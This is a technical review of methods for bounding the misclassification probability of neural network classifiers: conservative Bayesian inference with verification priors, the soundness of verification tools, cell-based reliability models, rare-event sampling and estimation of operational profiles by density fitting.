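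The bound depends on assumptions, and Zhao and colleagues name two ways these could fail. The verification tool may be faulty, or a neighbour of a known input may have a different true label. They write the assessor's doubt about such assumptions as 1 − θ, which gives the prior belief that conservative inference needs, $P(\lambda \le \varepsilon) = \theta$. If the assessor gives each failure a 5% probability, the probability of at least one is at most 10%, so θ is at least 0.9. It could be higher, since λ may be below ε even when an assumption fails, but 0.9 is the safe choice.

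Step 3 also depends on the network labelling the centre correctly, which the framework's definition of robustness doesn't require. A classifier that always answers "dog" would therefore pass verification around every input and give ε = 0. Counting only the balls whose centres the network labels correctly fixes this. Those centres can be training images, which is an advantage of the method because an assessor cannot reuse training images as operational tests.

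### How many tests the belief saves

Take a claim that λ is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. The closed form for $n$ from conservative inference gives the number of failure-free inputs required for different levels of coverage and confidence:

| Uncovered share ε | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83 | 326 | 569 |
| 0.005 | 149 | 585 | 1,021 |
| 0.009 | 741 | 2,917 | 5,093 |

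With ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.9, verification reduces the number of labelled inputs needed from the classical 299 to 83. At the same ε, there is no reduction if θ is below about 0.56.

The prior belief saves more testing when the claim is stricter. If the required bound is 0.0001 and ε is 0.00001, a θ of 0.9 reduces the required inputs from 29,956 to 8,302. But the proofs must cover 99.999% of the operational profile. Even for the modest claim in the table, they must cover more than 99%, because no amount of testing supports a claim at or below ε.

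### Coverage in many dimensions

On a line, a few balls cover most of the space. Suppose instead that an input consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, all combinations being equally likely, and that a verified ball spans half of each axis, which in the $L_\infty$ distance means a radius of 0.25. The ball covers half of a line, a quarter of a square, an eighth of a cube, and in general

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d = 2^{-d}$$

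of the space. With ten numbers per input the share is already below a thousandth, and it would take 1,024 such balls to cover everything.

Images have far more than ten numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems built on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which are small by practical standards but take 3,072 numbers each. A ball spanning half of each axis would cover about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of that space. The balls in the competition are much smaller, with radii of 2/255 or 8/255, meaning 2 or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. Ten thousand balls of the larger size would cover at most 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of the space. ε is then effectively 1, and the prior belief is only that the pmi is at most 1.

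Larger balls would not solve the problem, because they undermine the assumption about labels. Within a radius of 0.25, every pixel can change by a quarter of the full brightness range. An object whose brightness differs from its background by less than half the range can then become invisible, so the original label no longer holds. Enlarging the balls therefore increases coverage but removes the basis for θ.

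The uniform profile is unrealistic because most combinations of 3,072 numbers look like static, which no camera will ever send, and Zhao and colleagues say they chose it only for illustration. Useful coverage depends on the probability that an operational image falls close to a known one. Real images do cluster, but rarely that tightly. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step to each value in a known image and round to whole steps, the chance that all 3,072 values stay within two steps of the original is about 2 in 10¹⁷. They would almost certainly all stay within eight steps. A fixed camera watching identical parts under constant light might therefore get useful coverage at that radius, but a photograph of a new scene will differ from every stored one by more than eight steps somewhere.

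Certified accuracy could instead serve as an estimate of coverage, but it cannot bound λ more tightly than ordinary accuracy does. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier can certify for the whole surrounding ball, so it can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images. Ladner and colleagues report a convolutional network that classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at radius 2/255. If the test images represent operation, the certified accuracy suggests that λ is at most about 34%, while the ordinary accuracy already puts it near 16%.

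The framework's example is much more realistic for networks with few inputs. In one set of competition problems, networks use five numbers to advise aircraft on turns, and in another, properties must hold across an entire state space of two to six dimensions. With five inputs, 100,000 balls that each span a tenth of every axis can cover the whole space. If a formula or simulator can supply the correct answers, ε could be close to zero.

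### Where a number for θ could come from

Zhao and colleagues call the choice of θ an open challenge, and add that quantifying confidence is a problem for every safety argument, with or without neural networks. They mention expert judgement as one source for θ, citing a 2006 book on elicitation by O'Hagan and colleagues. But someone who is 90% sure that a pmi is at most 0.001 may never find out whether they were right, and so may never get the feedback that lets a weather forecaster learn from a few hundred days of forecasts. Experts are probably more reliable on narrower questions, such as whether a change of two brightness steps could alter what a picture shows. For balls that small the answer is nearly always no, so the doubt about labels can be small.

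They also suggest keeping a repository of networks developed in similar ways. To have 95% classical confidence that at least 90% of such networks meet the bound, an assessor needs 29 earlier networks that all met it. Checking one network against a bound of 0.001, at 95% confidence, takes 2,995 inputs without an error, so checking all 29 takes about 87,000. Collecting that much data isn't worthwhile if it only saves 216 tests on the thirtieth network. A repository could make sense for a manufacturer that already has the records from products in service, provided that the new network is like the old ones.

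Ladner and colleagues report the number of wrong answers from thirteen verification tools. Five gave none, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one wrong answer and 3,164 correct ones. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers, or 3.4% of its total, and nnenum gave 58, or 4%. Agate, a new tool that its developer describes as an early implementation, gave 955 wrong answers and 254 correct ones.

These counts are hard to translate into θ. They include both false proofs and claims of a counterexample made without a valid one, but only false proofs matter for coverage. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the organisers also usually detect a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample.

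The error count also depends on the rule for accepting counterexamples. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that rounding could make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another, so they scored the same runs twice. A strict rule gave 62 errors across all the tools, and a tolerance of one millionth gave 495. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples that work only within a tolerance as proof that another tool was wrong.

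Even if an assessor accepts the counts, the rate of false proofs is not the probability that the whole argument is wrong. If one proof in 1,000 is false, the chance that 10,000 proofs are all sound is about 1 in 22,000, so a θ that required every proof to be sound would be close to zero. It makes more sense to add the rate of false proofs to ε, treating the network as if it failed throughout every wrongly certified ball. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, gave 1,947 proofs with no detected error, so by the classical formula its rate of false proofs is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Adding this bound would raise an ε of 0.001 to roughly 0.0025 and, if θ stayed at 0.9, raise the number of tests needed from 83 to 100.

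That calculation assumes that errors fall at random among the balls, but they cluster. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors in 2026, 86 came from a single set of problems about sentence classifiers, as did 54 of nnenum's 58. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in 26 small networks trained with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks cannot find. α,β-CROWN made false claims on only two of the networks, and on one of those it "verified" all nine properties that the planted counterexamples violate.

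The cause was a bug in a shared software library, which assumed that an average-pooling layer, which replaces each patch of values with their mean, always moves by the width of one patch. NeuralSAT uses the same library and gave false proofs on the same two networks, so an assessor who ran both tools and relied on their agreement would have been misled. The developers have since fixed the bug. For θ, the frequency per network (here 2 in 26, or about 8%) is more relevant than the frequency per proof, since such a bug can invalidate the coverage of a whole network. But Zhou and colleagues designed their networks to expose bugs, so the 8% should not be used as an estimate for ordinary networks.

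Even without bugs, a verifier's guarantee may not apply to the deployed network, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic and the deployed network rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a guarantee about the exact network need not hold for the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the machine's operations, and these defeated every verifier they tested.

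Rounding errors add very little doubt to a robustness certificate if the assessor trusts the source of the network's weights, but a good deal if the weights come from an unknown source, because someone may have tampered with them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for counterexamples to the certificates issued by a certifier with machine-checked code. On three normally trained image classifiers, the search found no counterexample for any certified test image at the usual radius. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, the certifier was wrong about at least 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the images it certified on the three models, although their accuracy had fallen by less than two percentage points.

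### The missing case study

Zhao and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by promising concrete case studies, but no published study seems to have taken a real network, computed ε from verified balls, argued for a value of θ and updated the result with operational data. In 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* still described conservative inference for binary classifiers as preliminary work.

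The cell-based model of 2021 needs only an estimate of the error rate in each small region, not a proof. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) had already shown how to get such estimates by sampling, even for networks too large to verify.

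## Dividing inputs into cells and measuring the errors in each

Sampling a small region gives an error rate only if someone knows the right answer for every sample. Nobody can label by hand the thousands of points that a computer draws from each region, so the cell-based model makes the regions small enough for one label to cover all of them. Dong and colleagues divide the input space into $m$ such cells. If cell $c_i$ has the true label $y_i$, its unastuteness $\lambda_i$ and the pmi of the whole classifier are

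$$\lambda_i = 1 - R_M(c_i, y_i), \qquad \lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i$$

where $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input lands in the cell. The sum is exact, because it only cuts the integral for λ into pieces. The uncertainty is in the quantities that go into it. For $\lambda_i$, it comes from the size of the cell, its label, and the choice of points to sample.

### How far apart the classes lie

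A cell can have a single true label only if inputs with different labels are farther apart than the cell is wide. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the $L_\infty$ distance from each training image in four standard image datasets to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset beside the radius that researchers usually allow an attacker.

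| Dataset | Smallest distance (2r) | r | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Distances from test images to the nearest training image of another class were slightly larger. Dong and colleagues summarise this evidence as showing that r is normally three to seven times the usual radius. That range is actually for the full distance, 2r, and excludes Restricted ImageNet, where 2r is 36 times the usual radius. For house numbers, r is only one and a half times the usual radius.

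The figures also depend on data cleaning. SVHN contained one image that appeared twice with different labels, which makes the smallest distance zero. Yang and colleagues removed that pair and one very noisy image out of 73,257, and they found similar duplicates and noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. Removing them is reasonable when asking whether a robust and accurate classifier could exist, but images such as a smudged digit that could be a 3 or an 8 will still appear in operation.

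Yang and colleagues note that they measured datasets, not the distribution the data came from. They argue that if images from different classes do come close to each other, this happens too rarely to show up in the test sets. A reliability claim may concern events that rare. If none of 10,000 test images lies close to the wrong class, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 operational images do.

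In some tasks, an image can have more than one label. Dong and colleagues applied their model to an underwater robot whose camera can see a pipe and a gas canister in the same frame. They discarded the images with more than one label before estimating r, and then chose a radius of 0.06, or about 15 of the 255 steps of brightness. The resulting separation holds for the single-label images they kept, but the robot will also see images with several labels.

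### A grid of 62,500 cells

The model's running example has only two numbers per input. It comes from Siemens Mobility's *AI Dependability Assessment Student's Challenge*, in which one player picks a subset S of the unit square and a probability distribution on the square, then draws points from the distribution and colours them. The other player trains a classifier on the points and states an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point.

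Dong and colleagues estimated r as 0.004013 from the distances between training points of different colours. They rounded this down to 0.004 and divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells with sides of that length, each with an area of 0.000016. They call 0.004 the cell's "radius", but clarify in a footnote that it is the side length. Two points in the same cell are never more than 0.004 apart, so no cell can hold training points of both colours.

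This guarantee covers only the points already collected. The estimate of r is a minimum over pairs of points, so it can only fall or stay the same as more points are added. Suppose the points are scattered uniformly at random over the square, red on the left half and green on the right. The closest pair of opposite colours is typically about 0.009 apart with 1,000 points, about 0.002 apart with 10,000, and less than 0.0001 apart with a million. The true separation is zero, because red and green points can lie arbitrarily close to the dividing line, so the estimate mostly reflects the size of the dataset.

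The experiments show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues estimated r as 0.004392 on a sparse synthetic dataset and 0.002001 on a dense one, which gave the dense dataset four times as many cells. However, Siemens Mobility assumed that the two areas in its challenge were ideally separated. If that means there is an empty strip between them, the estimate will eventually settle at the width of the strip or half of it. If it means only that the areas don't overlap, the estimate will keep shrinking.

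Dong and colleagues suggest monitoring r as labelled data comes in and redrawing the grid when r changes significantly. This is workable in two dimensions, where halving the side of a cell quadruples the number of cells, but no grid is practical for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so even cells with sides of 0.6, the width of a ball of radius 0.3, would number at least $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. They therefore give up the full partition for image datasets and examine balls centred on reconstructions of images that they already have. Each ball takes the label of the original image.

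### Who decides the right answer

Software testers call whatever supplies the correct answers an oracle. In the cell-based model, the oracle depends on what the cell contains.

If the labelled points in a cell agree, their label becomes the cell's true label. If they disagree, a class boundary must run through the cell, and Dong and colleagues set its unastuteness to 1, as though the classifier were wrong everywhere inside. This conservative rule seldom applies, because the cells are narrower than the estimated separation and training points in the same cell therefore always agree. It applies only when later data show that the estimate was too large.

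Most cells in a fine grid contain no labelled points. For these, the reliability model draws random points from the cell, runs the classifier on them and takes the most common prediction as the true label. The labels used to count the classifier's errors in these cells therefore come from the classifier itself.

Suppose there are two classes, and in some empty cell the true label is red but the classifier answers green on 95% of inputs. The vote makes green the true label. The 5% of inputs on which the classifier correctly answered red then become its errors, and the cell enters the sum with an unastuteness of 0.05 instead of 0.95. In general, with two classes and a true error rate of $e$, the recorded rate is

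$$\min(e,\, 1-e)$$

The recorded error rate can never exceed one half. Once the true error rate passes one half, the recorded rate falls as the classifier gets worse, so a classifier that is wrong on every input in the cell has a recorded error rate of zero.

The classifier that always answers "dog" gets a unanimous vote in every empty cell, so its estimated unastuteness there is zero, whatever the cell really contains. When the vote serves as the oracle, the model measures only whether the classifier's predictions agree with each other, which is robustness rather than astuteness.

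They justify the vote by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. With two classes this is enough, because the classifier is then right more than half the time, and the right label wins the vote given enough samples. With ten classes it isn't enough, because random guessing is right only 10% of the time. A classifier could give the right label to 30% of the inputs in a cell and one particular wrong label to 50%. It would be three times as accurate as guessing, but the wrong label would win the vote, and the recorded error rate would be 50% when the true rate is 70%. To guarantee the right result, they would have to assume that the true label is the classifier's most common answer in the cell, which is close to what the assessor is trying to find out.

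In a cell with a single true label, the mistake always makes the recorded error too low, because no label can match the classifier's answers more often than the most common answer does. In cells that straddle a boundary between labels, the recorded error can be too high or too low. For example, if an empty cell is 60% red and 40% green, a perfect classifier would be recorded as wrong on 40% of it, since the vote goes to red. A classifier that calls the whole cell red would have a recorded error of zero, although it is wrong on 40% of the cell.

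The effect of empty cells depends on how often operational inputs land in them. A training set of 5,000 points can occupy at most 5,000 of the 62,500 cells, so at least 92% are empty. If the points are spread evenly, the next input also has a 92% chance of landing in an empty cell. The chance is lower when the operational profile is concentrated. An assessor can estimate it by dividing the number of cells that hold exactly one point by the total number of points, which is the Good–Turing estimate. Reporting this estimate alongside the pmi would help a regulator see how much of the probability lies in cells labelled by the classifier's own vote.

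Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the classifier does very badly in some regions, and suggest finding a way to detect such regions or paying people to label more cells. Labelling the empty cells with the largest $Op_i$ first would be the obvious use of a small budget.

Another option is to give an empty cell the label of the nearest labelled point. A theorem by Yang and colleagues lends this some support. If the classes are r-separated, assigning each input to the nearest class gives the right label everywhere within r of a real example, because the input is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other. The theorem assumes that the location of each class is known, but a finite sample only approximates it. When data are sparse, the nearest point's label may well be wrong for the cell, but these errors would at least not copy those of the classifier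 under assessment.

### Counting errors in a cell

Once a cell has a label, the simplest way to estimate its unastuteness is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws $n$ points from the cell, runs the classifier on each, and takes the fraction it misclassifies. If $w$ of the $n$ answers differ from the cell's label, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{w}{n}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \frac{w\,(n-w)}{n^2\,(n-1)}$$

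If 12 of 1,000 points are wrong, the estimate is 0.012 with a standard error of about 0.0034. In the running example, computing the estimate took 0.04 seconds per cell, or about 42 minutes for the whole grid.

If no sample is wrong, the second formula gives an estimate of zero and a variance of zero, as if the assessor were certain that the cell contains no errors. But after 1,000 correct answers, the classical formula for a clean run still allows an error rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. Most cells of a good classifier will have no observed errors, so they will add nothing to the estimated uncertainty of the total. A uniform prior would instead give a cell with 1,000 correct answers an expected error rate of 1/1,002 and a nonzero variance, though that rate may be too pessimistic when 60,000 neighbouring cells are also clean.

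Taking more samples becomes impractical when errors are rare. Simple Monte Carlo needs roughly $100/p$ samples to estimate an error rate $p$ to within about 10%, so measuring an error rate of one in a million in a single cell takes about 100 million runs of the classifier.

### Reaching rare errors in stages

For image classifiers, Dong and colleagues use adaptive multilevel splitting, the sampling method from *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* by Stefan Webb and three colleagues. The method replaces one rare event with a sequence of common ones.

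The method needs a score that shows how close an input is to misclassification. Networks compute a number for each label and return the label with the highest, so the score can be the highest number among the wrong labels minus the number for the right label. It is negative when the classifier is right and zero or more when it is wrong. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 points from the cell and compute their scores.
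2. Find the score that the top 1,000 points reach, say −8. The chance that a random point scores at least −8 is about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 9,000 points and replace them with copies of the top 1,000.
4. Move every point 1,000 small random steps inside the cell, refusing any step that would take its score below −8. The copies drift apart until they again resemble 10,000 independent draws, but only from the part of the cell that scores at least −8.
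5. Go back to step 2 with the new points, and repeat until at least 1,000 of them are misclassified.

The estimate is the product of the shares from all the rounds. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the points, and 3,000 of the 10,000 points are then misclassified, the unastuteness is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10 million.

Each round of random steps takes up to 10 million runs of the classifier, so this estimate would take about 60 million. Simple Monte Carlo would need around 330 million for similar precision, so the gain at this level is modest. For an error rate 100,000 times smaller, splitting takes five more rounds, for a total of about 110 million runs, while simple Monte Carlo takes 33 trillion. Dong and colleagues describe this advantage as the computation for splitting growing with the logarithm of the rarity. Their formula multiplies the number of rounds by the number of samples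 per round, and that number has to include the random steps, which account for nearly all the runs.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the network's 500 safety properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 in runs of about three seconds. Simple Monte Carlo with ten billion samples took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest. On a network with about two million parameters, trained on photographs in 100 categories, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate, while simple Monte Carlo took an hour.

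The two methods agreed wherever simple sampling could find errors, but it gave no comparison for rarer ones. In theory the estimate is unbiased if the random steps mix the points perfectly, but real steps don't. Webb and colleagues found that colour images needed more steps than digits for the same accuracy, and that keeping more than a tenth of the points per round introduced a bias. A small region of misclassified inputs surrounded by inputs with very low scores would also be hard to reach, because the points move towards regions where the classifier is close to changing its answer.

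The procedure would also run forever in a cell without errors. The user therefore sets a threshold, and the algorithm stops and returns zero when the running estimate falls below it. As in simple sampling, this zero means that the algorithm found no errors.

Dong and colleagues report running times of 0.43 seconds per ball for digits and 6.74 seconds for small colour photographs. At 6.74 seconds each, the 25,000 balls they examined for one colour-image network take nearly two days.

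### Proofs instead of samples

A formal verifier could replace the sampling. If it proves that the classifier gives the right label throughout a cell, the cell's unastuteness is zero. Often it can prove this for only part of the cell. Dong and colleagues say the unastuteness can then be set, conservatively, to the proportion of the cell that the proven region covers.

This must be a slip, because the covered share is where the classifier is known to be right. Under the printed rule, a proof covering the whole cell would give an error rate of 1, and no proof would give 0. The conservative value is the uncovered share. For example, if the verifier proves the answer correct in a central square with sides of 0.0038 inside a square cell with sides of 0.004, the proof covers $0.95^2$, or about 90%, of the cell. The unastuteness is then at most 0.0975, whereas the printed rule gives 0.9025.

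With the correction, the approach is sound but suits only inputs with few dimensions. A proven region that spans 95% of the ball along each of the 784 axes of a digit image covers only $0.95^{784}$ of the ball's volume, about 3 parts in 10¹⁸. A partial proof is therefore almost useless for images, so the verifier has to cover the whole ball or the assessor has to sample.

### One image, three tools

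Dong and colleagues compared their local estimates with the results of two other tools on single test images. DeepFool is an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a network change its answer. ERAN is a verifier that bounds the network's outputs over a whole ball of inputs, and certifies the ball if the label stays the same everywhere within those bounds. They ran the tools on two versions of each network, one trained normally and one trained adversarially, on images altered to fool it.

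| Network | Ball radius | Estimated unastuteness | Smallest change found by DeepFool | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | unverified |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | unverified |
| Colour images, normal training | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | unverified |
| Colour images, adversarial training | 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | unverified |

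ERAN returned "unverified" both for a ball in which 42% of the inputs are misclassified and for balls in which errors are almost impossible to find by chance. That result can mean either that the ball contains an adversarial example or that the outer bound was too loose to tell. The sampled estimates distinguish these cases.

In the first row, the estimate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ is above zero, and splitting returns a number above zero only after it has found misclassified points. So an adversarial example exists within 0.3 of that digit, and no sound verifier could have certified the ball. DeepFool missed it because the closest one it found lay just outside the ball. The values in the second and fourth rows are nearly identical, although they come from different networks and images. Both match $e^{-50}$, or 1.93 × 10⁻²², and the algorithm's stopping threshold is set on a logarithmic scale. They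 are probably the threshold at which the runs stopped, in which case the true values are below 2 × 10⁻²² and may be zero.

With one image per row, the comparison illustrates how the outputs differ, but cannot show how often they would.

### What uniform sampling leaves out

At an unastuteness of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹, a computer drawing a billion points a second from this ball would take about 54 years, on average, to find a misclassified one. No engineer could claim a failure rate that low for a physical device. The figure relies on the assumption that inputs in a cell are uniformly distributed.

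A uniform draw from a ball of radius 0.3 around a digit changes each of the 784 pixels independently by a random amount of up to 0.3 in either direction. The result looks like the digit under heavy static. The changes mostly cancel out, so the image's average brightness hardly moves. The chance that it rises by 0.1 or more is below one in 10⁶⁰.

Suppose a scanner's exposure drifts, so that the brightness of whole images varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and suppose the classifier misreads every digit that is brighter than normal by 0.1 or more. It will then misread 2.3% of the scanner's images. The misread images all lie inside the ball, but uniform sampling would almost never produce one, and splitting would most likely stop at its threshold and return zero.

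Other ordinary changes move an image outside the ball. If a digit shifts sideways by one pixel, a black pixel next to a white stroke may become white. That pixel changes by almost 1, while the ball allows only 0.3, yet a person would barely notice the difference. Yang and colleagues warn that distance-based perturbations cover only a small part of what an attacker might do, and that real tasks such as driving need a broader notion of robustness than researchers had studied.

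The uniform assumption can also make a classifier look worse than it is. The normally trained colour-image network misclassified 42% of the noisy versions of one photograph, but 8.5% of ordinary test images. Independent noise of up to 25 brightness steps on every pixel is unusual for a working camera, so 42% is probably higher than the network's error rate on realistic variations of that photograph.

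Dong and colleagues conjecture that uniform noise is the common case because the inputs in a small cell differ only in minor disturbances. This is plausible for a two-dimensional cell with sides of 0.004, where a uniform distribution approximates almost any smooth one well. It is much less plausible for a ball in 784 or 3,072 dimensions, even if its radius is small. Dong and colleagues accept that real inputs may follow "natural variations" such as changes in lighting, and that a safety argument has to justify whichever distribution it uses.

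Webb and colleagues designed their splitting method to work with any distribution of inputs, so an assessor could draw brightness, blur and viewing angle from measured ranges instead of adding random noise to each pixel. Those measurements are usually missing. A cell typically holds one recorded input or none, which is not enough to show how inputs vary within it. Repeated recordings of the same object under changing conditions, such as video from a fixed camera over several days, would be a better source.

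Varying the cell size is also a simple way to check whether the assumption matters for a given system. If the cells partition the input space, their labels are right, and the distribution within each cell is the operational one, λ is the same for any cell size, because the sum only regroups the same integral. Dong and colleagues applied their model to CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, and varied the radius of the balls. The estimated failure probability rose with the radius, which they found intuitive because larger disturbances cause more uncertainty. But the patients were the same at every radius, so at least part of the estimate must come from the assessor's choice of radius.

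## Estimating how often each kind of input occurs

Errors in a cell contribute to λ in proportion to the cell's weight $Op_i$, the probability that the next operational input lands there. Dong and colleagues estimate these weights by fitting a smooth density to the recorded inputs. Counting the recorded inputs in each cell would give zero weight to the empty cells, which are the great majority in a fine grid, even though future inputs could land in them.

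### Spreading each input over its surroundings

Their method, kernel density estimation, replaces each recorded input $X_j$ with a small hill of probability and adds up the hills. For $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each, the estimate at a point $x$ is

$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the hill, here a Gaussian bell, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. Dong and colleagues print the factor as $1/(nh)$, which is correct only for one coordinate. With two coordinates and their bandwidth it would make every density five times too small, though standard software uses the right factor.

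The weight of a cell is the density at its centre times its volume, which is 0.000016 in the running example. A cell with a density of 2 at its centre gets a weight of 0.000032, twice what it would get if inputs were spread evenly over the unit square.

The bandwidth in that example is 0.2 and the cells have sides of 0.004, so each hill is about fifty cells wide in every direction. The weights of neighbouring cells therefore differ by at most about 11%, and the estimated profile has no detail at the scale of the small regions the grid could pick out. Suppose a tenth of all operational inputs fall within 0.02 of one point and the rest are spread evenly. The true weight of that disc is about 0.1, but its estimated weight is roughly 0.0016. If the classifier fails throughout the disc, the model misses almost all of those failures.

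Dong and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.2 by cross-validation, which selects the value that best predicts held-out points. A cluster with a tenth of the data would probably have lowered the bandwidth, but one with a thousandth hardly affects it, even though the smaller cluster matters just as much to a claim that λ is at most 0.001.

Smoothing also flattens peaks. At this bandwidth, a round peak in the profile with a standard deviation of 0.2 loses half its height. In the running example, the classifier's mistakes lie near a class boundary in the middle of the square, where the inputs are also densest, so flattening probably lowers the estimate of λ. Smoothing also moves some probability outside the square. If the inputs were spread evenly, 29% of the probability would end up outside, and the weights of all 62,500 cells would add up to 0.71. The published formulas don't rescale the weights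 to add up to 1.

### What the bootstrap measures

To express doubt about the weights, Dong and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ points from the data with replacement, so that some points appear twice and others not at all, fit the density again, and repeat this $B$ times. The variance at a point is the scatter of the refitted densities, and the variance of the cell's weight follows from the volume $v_c$:

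$$\hat\sigma_B^2(x) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\widehat{Op}^{\,b}(x) - \hat\mu_B(x)\right)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Op_i) = v_c^2\,\hat\sigma_B^2(x_{c_i})$$

where $\hat\mu_B$ is the average of the refits. This captures the luck of which inputs were recorded. It doesn't capture the smoothing, because every refit uses the same bandwidth and blurs the profile in the same way. A wide bandwidth even makes the estimate look better. With 1,000 evenly spread points, refits at a bandwidth of 0.2 would scatter by about 3% of the density, and at 0.004 by about 220%. The small variance at 0.2 is therefore partly a result of assuming that the profile is smooth.

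### Compressing images first

For images, Dong and colleagues estimate the density in a smaller space. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The list has 8 numbers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 16 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The procedure is:

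1. Encode every recorded image as a point in the compressed space.
2. Fit a kernel density to those points.
3. Decode each point into a clean image.
4. Draw a ball around that image in the original pixel space, with a radius below the separation distance, and give the ball the density of its compressed point as its weight.

The 2021 version of the model, by Zhao and colleagues, divided the compressed space itself into cells and examined only the most probable ones. Both versions assume that an image's label depends on its features and not on individual pixels.

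Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, refined the density estimate. A variational encoder maps each image to a small Gaussian cloud instead of a single point, so they used the width of each cloud as the bandwidth for that image. To check the fit, they drew 1,000 points from the density, decoded them into images, and measured how far the statistics of those images were from those of the training set. The distance was 0.395 for digits and 0.285 for colour photographs, against 13.7 and 12.1 for points drawn evenly from the compressed space. The fitted density is clearly better than a uniform one, but the measure compares only averages and covariances over the whole set, so it would hardly change if a rare kind of image had ten times too much weight.

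The same experiments give some reason to doubt that the compressed images keep the features that decide the label. Huang and colleagues clustered the compressed images and scored how well the clusters matched the true classes, with 1 for a perfect match. The scores were 0.565 for digits, 0.105 for colour photographs and 0.015 for house numbers.

### Is the density the probability of the ball?

A density must be multiplied by a volume to give a probability. In the unit square, every cell has the same volume, so the density alone ranks the cells correctly. For images, the relevant volume is the region of compressed space that the images in the ball occupy, and it can vary from ball to ball. Huang and colleagues take the probability of a pixel region to be proportional to the density at its compressed point. Leaving out the volume is valid only if it is the same for every ball, in which case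 it cancels because the final estimate divides by the sum of the weights.

Small differences in scale compound with each dimension. If the encoder stretches one ball 10% more than another along every axis, their volumes differ by a factor of 2.1 in 8 dimensions and 4.6 in 16. Training makes such differences likely. Part of the autoencoder's objective pulls the cloud of all encoded images towards a standard bell shape, whatever the data look like, and one way to achieve this is to give common kinds of image more room. Their density then looks ordinary, and how common they are is reflected in the volume instead, which the weights don't account for.

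The ball may also exclude the images that determine its weight. In the underwater robot study, Dong and colleagues compressed images from 196,608 numbers to 8 and reported a reconstruction loss of about 0.003 on test images. If that is the average squared error per number, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is 0.055. The ball has a radius of 0.06, and it contains an image only if all 196,608 numbers are within that distance of the corresponding numbers at its center. A typical photograph therefore almost certainly lies outside the ball around its reconstruction. In 2026, Zhao made the related point that closeness in a compressed representation does not by itself show that two inputs pose the same task.

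The 2022 version draws its balls at random from the recorded data and then weights them by density, which causes a further problem. If the data come from operation, common inputs already appear more often, so the weighting counts their frequency twice. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are of a common kind and 100 are of a rare kind, and both kinds fill equal volumes of compressed space. A common image then has nine times the density of a rare one, so the common kind gets a total weight of 8,100 against 100. The share of the rare kind falls from 10% to 1.2%, and if the classifier fails on every rare image, the estimate of λ falls with it. Dong and colleagues found that weighting lowered the estimate for digits far below the plain average and attributed this to a very uneven profile, but counting twice would have the same effect. If the data were operational, the plain average over the balls would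 be the better estimate.

### How much data a density needs

The accuracy of a kernel estimate depends on the bandwidth in two ways. The variance is proportional to $1/(nh^d)$, because about $nh^d$ points lie within reach of any location, and the squared error from smoothing is proportional to $h^4$ for a smooth density. The best bandwidth balances the two, which gives $h \propto n^{-1/(d+4)}$. The squared error, added up over the whole space, then falls as

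$$n^{-4/(d+4)}$$

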